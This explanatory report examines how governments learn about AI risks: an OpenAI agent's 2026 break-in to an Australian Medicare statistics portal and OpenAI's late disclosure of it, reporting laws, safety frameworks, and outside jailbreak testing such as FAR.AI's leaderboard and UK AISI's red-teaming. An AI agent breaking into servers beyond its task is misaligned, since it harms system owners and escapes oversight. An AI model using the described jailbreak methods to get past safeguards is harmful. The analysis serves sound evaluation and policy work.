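# Outside testers of AI models as a source of safety information for governments

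## Why do governments depend on AI companies for safety information?

Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments get most of their information about the risks from these companies. Some governments have also set up their own testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some outsiders test models that anyone can use by trying to break their safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks). Some nonprofits also examine models and internal records that a company agrees to show them.

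### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates this dependence. OpenAI had set an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, here with access to the internet) to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government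 website.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for nearly two months. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, and OpenAI then began reviewing its old training and testing runs. By 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare breach. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

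Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident a few days later. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he complains that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government. He also said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. The harm therefore seems to have been small, and the case is mostly of interest for who knew about the incident and when.

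The agent broke into a government server, and for 83 days nobody in the government seems to have known. It's reasonable to blame Services Australia for some of this, since the portal was an old system and the agency had its own logs. A victim's logs can show that someone sent strange instructions to a server, but not that the sender was an unreleased AI model, what its task was, or what else it tried that night. To learn that, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, had to ask OpenAI.

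Even the first official account was somewhat incomplete. Information Age's September article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describing the agent's contacts with three other websites as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had sought non-public data from one of those sites, which belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it tried Medicare.

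OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company had apparently already begun to do this. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That may well be true, but the transcripts belong to Anthropic, so a member of parliament who doubted the answer could not simply rerun the search.

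Both companies conceded that they currently decide whether to report such incidents, and both said they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report that draws on Reuters. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027. The government has not released its own full review of the incident, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

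### What only the developer holds

The Medicare agent ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. No member of the public could have tested it. Companies run models like this internally for research and testing, and only they know how much they use them and for what.

AI companies also keep versions without safeguards of the models they release. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon will usually get a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model could have helped. Someone with access to the version without safeguards can ask it the same question and grade the answer.

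AI companies also hold training data and incident logs. Training data can show whether a model had already seen the questions on a safety test, which would make its score less meaningful. Incident logs show what models did when nobody was watching closely, but a company may not have read all of its logs. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the Medicare breach was among them for 54 days before the company wrote it up. A government that relies on a company for incident reports therefore depends on how thoroughly the company checks its logs, as well as on its honesty.

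### The documents that officials receive

Officials get this information mostly from documents, and the companies write nearly all of them. A system card, published with a new model, describes the developer's tests and safeguards. A risk report is a longer argument about how much risk the company's models pose. It is public, but sometimes there is also a fuller private version. A safety framework sets out in advance how the company will look for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. An incident notice is a report to an authority or a victim that something has already gone wrong.

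All of these give conclusions but leave out most of the material someone would need to check them. The email to Services Australia is a fairly good example. OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. It also said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia was able to test the account of what the model did against its own server, and it did so. The statement about patient records came from OpenAI's review of its own records, though the company offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

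System cards have had a more technical gap, which concerns the stage at which the company tested the model. Pre-mitigation results measure what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, while post-mitigation results measure how it behaves with them in place, including when someone tries to get around them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an essay from the research group FAR.AI, argues that a report needs both. Pre-mitigation results give officials an idea of the worst case, in which an attacker steals the model or finds a way past its refusals. Post-mitigation results indicate how likely ordinary users are to get past the safeguards. But a model might pass a safety test only because it is weak at chemistry, in which case the result doesn't show whether the same safeguards would hold on a successor that is better at it.

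The essay includes a small experiment on four models that are now old. The researchers first gave each model questions from WMDP-Chem, which measures potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to set off the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
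|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | below 15% |

Judged by knowledge scores alone, GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying. An official who saw only the compliance scores would see no difference between o1 and the two models that knew much less, and would have no particular reason to worry about someone stealing it. The researchers set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they acknowledge are arbitrary, and only GPT-4o was above both.

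The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so the experiment's first column is only a proxy for pre-mitigation ability. A model's score on mild chemistry questions is at best a rough guide to how much it could help with a weapon, which the developers could have measured directly. For this reason, the essay recommends that government institutes get access to pre-mitigation models under strict security.

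Companies differed at the time in which results they published. OpenAI reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic reported pre-mitigation results from "low-refusal" versions of its models without clearly defining the term, Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. These models are several generations out of date, so this comparison is not a ranking of today's system cards. It does show how much system cards can vary when each company decides what to include.

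### What the law makes companies report

Some of that choice is now going away, at least in the United States. The California Legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislators put nearly the same sentence into the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

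The New York text places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They can include all this in a system card. California's requirements are much the same, according to the law-firm summary in ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Companies only have to disclose the role of outside evaluators, so as the New York text reads, a company that used none could comply by saying so.

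Both states let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In New York, a company that does so must describe the nature of its redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, but this rule doesn't require it to send that text to anyone.

An early version of California's SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for models that they use only in-house. A later amendment removed this requirement, according to a legislative bill analysis, and companies instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The same set of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also requires large developers to submit summaries, every three months unless the company and the state agree on another schedule,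 and the state must restrict who sees them. Officials in both states will therefore learn something about unreleased models, but from summaries that the developers write.

One might expect the incident-reporting rules in these laws to help most with a case like Medicare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives California's deadline as 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours after the company determines that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If both periods had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's law and by 27 August under California's, while Services Australia got its email on 10 September.

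But it is doubtful that either clock would have started, at least under New York's wording. The statute limits critical safety incidents to four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, where catastrophic means a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
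- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

On the facts reported so far, the Medicare breach fits none of them. The last comes closest, but no one has reported that the agent deceived OpenAI; it got around a barrier on someone else's server. The definition seems meant to cover disasters and the clearest warnings of one. A sensible argument for this is that a state office notified of every odd thing an agent did would get more notices than it could handle. But it leaves officials with no right to hear about smaller incidents from which they might learn how these systems fail.

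The public will see even less. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which is clearly justified when a report describes a security hole that others could use. From 2028, New York will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. California may share reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with foreign governments, so a country in Australia's position could not count on California for a warning.

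New York also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. I expect this to deter false reports more than reports that give little information.

The EU AI Act puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

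### How much the safety frameworks promise

These laws rely heavily on the frameworks. In New York and California, a company can face a fine for breaking its own framework, so it matters what the frameworks commit companies to. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure this for twelve companies.

The researchers based 65 criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and included their reasoning and quotations from the company's framework. They then weighted the criteria to get an overall score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion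 would have scored 54%, so the low marks are only partly due to the criteria asking for things that nobody in the industry does.

The companies scored especially poorly on independent oversight. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Both are checks by the company's own staff, which are presumably easier to promise than checks by outsiders. Elsewhere, the frameworks frequently use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", often for the biggest decisions, such as whether to pause development. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders have a "limited basis for assessing whether current practices are adequate".

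The exact scores deserve limited weight, partly because the researchers graded companies against their own ideal. The standard comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The scores also involve judgment, as the researchers admit, and they measure whether a commitment is written down, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company with a vague framework might be careful in practice, but an official who has only the framework can't tell, and that would be true even if the study had used different criteria. Vague wording also makes the fines look weaker than they did at first, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

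### Two kinds of outsider

Governments could try to close these gaps by demanding more from companies, and some are seeking the legal power to do so. Meanwhile, they can learn from people who work for neither the developer nor the state.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its claims about risk. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that takes no payment from developers for its assessments. In principle, an evaluator can have access to everything the public can't reach, including unreleased models, versions without safeguards, logs and staff. The fullest form is employee-like access, which is close to what the company's own risk assessment team has. An evaluator with such access to OpenAI over the summer might have found the Medicare breach in August, or even before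 the company did.

It would have needed OpenAI's permission, however, and companies attach terms to such permission. A company may have a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the evaluator's report before publication, or publication approval, which lets it decide whether the report appears. In November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic with most of the key evidence redacted, and a UK parliamentary committee has since asked for the full text.

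The other kind of outside tester, the jailbreaker, needs no permission to start. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. Looking for jailbreaks is a form of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would. Anyone with an account can do it, and the company can't edit the result in advance. Jailbreakers can check a company's claim that the safeguards on a released model work, but they could not have tested the Medicare agent, because it was not a public product.

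## How do outsiders test a model's safeguards, and what have they found?

Most jailbreakers use the same products as everyone else. Hobbyists type into a chatbot or send requests through a developer account, and many post what works on social media. Others keep a good method to themselves, since the company will probably block it once it finds out. A post usually shows that the model gave one harmful answer, but not how many attempts failed first or whether the method would work on a different question.

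Academics and journalists mostly have the same access as hobbyists, but they are more likely to count their failed attempts. Researchers in Italy used one method to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. NBC News reporters tried one simple jailbreak on several OpenAI models and recorded how often it worked (*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*, 2025).

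Security firms also test safeguards, either on their own initiative or for a client. One of them, Gray Swan AI, has run a jailbreaking competition with UK AISI. AI companies also organise campaigns in which outside experts attack a model before its release, but the company usually publishes their results in its own system card.

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the mitigation-gap experiment, tests public models without asking permission and also tests unreleased models for many developers, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS who has reported jailbreaks himself. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its testing of GPT-5 and its disclosures prompted fixes at OpenAI and Google. When FAR.AI publishes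 rankings of companies, it is ranking some whose cooperation it needs for other work, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Government red teams have the deepest access. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the models it uses for safety monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic gave UK and US government testers access to its models and to the classifier it uses against jailbreaks, a separate model that flags harmful content. The testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. Working with OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in an AI agent. The company's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but the testers combined them with a known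 attack and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts.

### How a test runs

Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it over an alleged jailbreak that was limited to some cyber tasks. How testers decide that a jailbreak is real can therefore have serious consequences. FAR.AI's July 2026 test is a useful example because *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) documents it in detail.

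The researchers wrote 360 requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical attacks, biological attacks, explosive attacks, cyberattacks, and radiological and nuclear threats. Developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that fails in those domains is probably weak in the others too. Half the requests ask for information that is dangerous whatever reason the user gives. The other half are less technical but have an obviously harmful purpose. Two outside specialists rated each request in the first half for whether it made scientific sense and whether someone could reword it to look innocent. They agreed with each other less on chemistry and explosives than on the other domains.

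The researchers next sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it if even one answer was harmful. Claude Fable 5 never complied. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with one request out of 360, and xAI's Grok 4.5 with 15. Since the models complied with so few requests without a jailbreak, the jailbreak was almost certainly the reason when a model later answered them.

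The researchers assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried all 1,500 on all four models.

Grading the answers is hard because a model may open with a refusal and then help anyway, or agree and produce nothing useful. FAR.AI had another AI model score each answer for how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much it contained from a list of harmful details prepared for that request. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed on all three. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand, and the automatic grader matched their labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

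The 89% agreement between the humans and the grader is slightly too high because the team rechecked only the 84 answers on which they had disagreed, so agreement could rise from the original 86% but not fall. The people who checked the grader were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, but nobody assessed whether it was correct.

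Each company that receives jailbreak reports grades their severity on its own scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outsiders can't see the criteria, and that a top-severity finding at one company "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. They also point out that companies have a reason to grade low, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic has now published a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it extended to other risks.

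Testers finish by repeating a method, since a single success may be luck. FAR.AI first tried each jailbreak on eight requests in a domain and dropped it unless at least four succeeded. It tried those that passed on 24 new requests, again requiring at least half to succeed, and then on all 72. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

Other testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) uses the term for a jailbreak that gets a user through a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different organisations therefore aren't directly comparable.

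### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The four models were the companies' flagships in the week of 13 July 2026. The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
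| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models are not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor, Grok 4.3, in four of the five domains. It improved only in biology, where the number the expert found fell from ten to zero.

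FAR.AI got $58 by dividing what it spent on Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which isn't quite what an attacker would pay for the first one. The technical report also estimates the cost for an attacker who stops at the first confirmed success, and this estimate discounts near-copies of the same method. By that estimate, a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206, while the simple average in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is $24. Both figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

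The technical results don't support the announcement's claim that the $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain. The $58 is the average for a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

Even the count of zero in biology may be too low, because the automatic grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in the human check. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't be quite that even, since FAR.AI found ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but the grader may have missed some on the newer model. This is less of a concern for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, because the red team read 200 answers from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and concluded that none were jailbreaks.

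The ranking seems fairly solid. It stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind their cost estimate, and in August the security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its own ranking. F5 added sixteen new models to its list that month, which shows how quickly such tables go out of date.

FAR.AI removed the operational details of its jailbreaks from the published report, but it offers the full version to government bodies and AI safety institutes on request.

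### Hours of expert work

UK AISI has often measured safeguards by how long its own experts need to break them. Davies calls this a rough metric, but unlike a fixed list of attacks, it accounts for experts changing their approach as they go. He compares two models released six months apart. Experts broke the older model's safeguards in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer model's.

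By December 2025 his team had nevertheless jailbroken every model it had tried. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. The time also depended heavily on the request. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. A system card may therefore be right to report strong biological safeguards even if a hobbyist can get the same model to answer other harmful requests within minutes.

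The institute's best-documented recent result concerns GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. Finding it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received for a retest had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that its final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified, though this result covers only methods OpenAI had already seen.

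FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 too and found no universal jailbreaks. The two results don't show whether OpenAI's changes had fixed the problem or whether six hours of expert work had produced something that was not on FAR.AI's list of 1,500.

### One jailbreak, several models

A much simpler test by NBC News in October 2025 shows how much a result can depend on which model a product uses. Reporters asked an innocuous question, added their jailbreak, and then asked a question the model should refuse.

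| OpenAI model | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) |

An official who looked only at the result for GPT-5, ChatGPT's flagship model at the time, would have been wrongly reassured. ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5-mini when they reached a usage limit (ten messages every five hours for free users), so someone could move in one afternoon from a model that refused every time to one that failed about half the time. The oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

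The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama, and all declined to give instructions for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But the reporters used only one method, which happened to work on some of OpenAI's models. A different method might have worked on the other companies' models and failed on OpenAI's, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were the worst in the industry.

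### What a failure to find a jailbreak shows

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which here is just under 1%. When all *n* attempts fail, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

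After 300 straight failures, the tester can be fairly confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. It could easily be 0.5%, which would still produce 300 straight failures 22% of the time. A 1% rate is enough for an attacker with a script, who could expect about ten successes from a thousand attempts.

The bound is much weaker with fewer attempts. GPT-5 refused all 20 attempts in the NBC News test, which gives an upper bound of about 15% on the jailbreak's success rate. A jailbreak that worked one time in ten would fail all 20 attempts in 12% of such tests.

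FAR.AI used the same rule for its "over $14,000" estimate. Since it found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, it assumed the highest success rate consistent with its failures and calculated an attacker's average spending at that rate. The figure therefore depends mostly on how much testing FAR.AI did. In the detailed estimates, every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak gets the same floor of $14,200, whether the true cost is $15,000 or $15 million.

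All of this assumes that the next attacker draws attempts from the same pool as the tester, and real attackers don't. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of FAR.AI's random combinations were universal jailbreaks, which would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3%. But 46% of the expert's combinations worked, though the expert relied on experience of what tends to work and hadn't tailored them to Gemini.

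Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent draws. If an attacker makes one attempt a minute and spends five hours finding out what the filters react to, the formula gives an upper bound of 1% after those 300 failures. The attacker could still use what they learned to develop a method in the sixth hour that works on every question. The pace in this example is invented, but UK AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 ended in roughly that way.

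Even the format of a test can change the result. Cisco compared attacks that use a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The conversation attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.4 (24.68%, compared with 2.74%) and Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%, compared with 18.10%). They succeeded less often against some other models, so officials can't just add a safety margin to a single-message score. Cisco sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding problems, though the mixed results make its findings a bit more believable.

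FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues describe their test as a minimum standard, meaning that a model that fails is weak but one that passes may still be insecure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) supports this caution. It concludes that even the best-tested models can still be broken by sustained automated attacks, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either of the two models the study covers.

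Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI found none in July. But on 3 August, five days after FAR.AI announced its leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got the model to help with cyberattacks.

### What a jailbreak does not show

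A successful jailbreak doesn't show that the model's answer would help anyone do harm. Researchers call the extra help a model gives "uplift", and they measure it by comparing what people can do with the model and without it.

NBC News showed ten of the answers about biological weapons to Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University. Individual steps often looked correct to her, but they seemed to come from different sources and probably would not have worked as a complete set of instructions. She also pointed out that much of the information can be found with an ordinary web search. Ten answers from one open-weight model is a small sample, but the test's 97.2% would be much less alarming if the rest were similar.

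In 2025, Anthropic commissioned an experiment that measured uplift more directly. Groups of eight to ten people without relevant scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude Opus 4. No group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, though those with Claude did somewhat better. That model is now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to how much newer models could help.

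A jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. Earlier studies found this, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that the effect disappears as models become more capable. Because they did not measure accuracy or uplift themselves, the leaderboard is only weak evidence of how much danger follows when a safeguard fails, though it is good evidence of which safeguards fail.

Cyber tests are more complicated still, because attackers and defenders often need the same answer from a model. The security firm LayerX found a simple way past Claude's safeguards that still worked weeks after it told Anthropic. The Star explains that closing the gap might have stopped some attackers, but might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. A tester who counts every such answer as a failure partly disagrees with the developer about what its model should refuse.

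### Do layered defences make single breaks unimportant?

Companies often respond to jailbreaks by pointing to other defences besides the model's training to refuse. Filters can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, and monitoring can lead to a ban for a user who keeps asking. An Anthropic spokesperson told The New York Times that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others".

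There is decent evidence that resistance to attack depends more on targeted safeguards than on a model's general ability. When OpenAI had experts attack GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, sustained effort got harmful answers out of the model itself. But a separate classifier caught the serious ones, and OpenAI reports that its final set of safeguards blocked all the verified cases. Davies also credits the improvement he has seen to targeted investment, such as classifiers around the model. In UK AISI's competition with Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

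FAR.AI's results are another test of the argument, because Google and xAI seem to filter some domains much more than others. The table shows the share of plain technical requests, with no jailbreak, that each system blocked before the model could answer. It also shows FAR.AI's more careful estimate of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked in advance | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked in advance | Grok 4.5: cost |
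|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 2.8% | $307 | 38.9% | $102 |
| Biological | 97.2% | none found | 80.6% | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 2.8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Both models were easy to jailbreak in every domain except biology, where an outer filter stopped most requests. Claude Fable 5's outer filter blocked every plain request in all five domains, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any of them. This link between outer filters and resistance to jailbreaks is what one would expect if layers matter a great deal, but it is only a correlation across a few models, and the biology jailbreaks that the grader missed weaken it a little. GPT-5.6 Sol also held up in chemistry with almost no blocking in advance, so other layers can work too.

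The same results show why having several layers of safeguards is not a good reason to dismiss a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the whole system that a customer reaches, including filters, so a jailbreak that worked on three quarters of its requests had got past every layer that acts on a request as it comes in. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also got answers to every query while OpenAI's cyber safeguards were in place. The companies' argument is much stronger against a hobbyist's screenshot of one bad answer than against either of these results.

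These tests barely cover the remaining safeguard, account monitoring. OpenAI can send suspicious accounts for human review, restrict them or ban them. FAR.AI's cost estimate includes only the price of the messages, not the cost of replacing banned accounts. The real cost of misusing Grok 4.5 could therefore be well above $58.

Anthropic's monitoring caught a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. But it caught them only after the attempts had begun, and no one outside the company can know how many others it missed. Experts who spoke to The New York Times doubted that monitoring is reliable, because companies have to watch an enormous amount of activity and don't want to lock out legitimate users.

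An attacker who loses an account can also move to a company with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it where no company can see the requests. Davies saw much less progress on safeguards for open-weight models, since users can alter them to remove the guardrails.

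## What happens to a jailbreak after it is found?

A tester who finds a serious jailbreak can report it to the company or a government, or post it online. That choice largely determines who else hears about it and whether anyone checks that the jailbreak no longer works.

### Telling the company

Many companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Those programmes cover more traditional problems, such as a way into another user's account. Google points people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could flag a bad answer but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement.

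SpaceXAI offers an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. This may have been disorganisation, but he and Gleave also suggest a legal motive. If someone later sues over harm a model caused, a written record that the company knew about the weakness could help to prove negligence.

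Knowing people at the company helps somewhat. Gleave says developers listen to reports from FAR.AI. But they often dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to make one.

### Bounties and confidentiality agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's general disclosure page invites anyone to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", but testers in the weapons programmes have to apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms as barring participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

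Under these terms the company learns of the jailbreak immediately, while the public and the government may never hear of it. A tester could presumably try the method again after a fix, but couldn't tell anyone if it still worked. It is also unclear whether the tester may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

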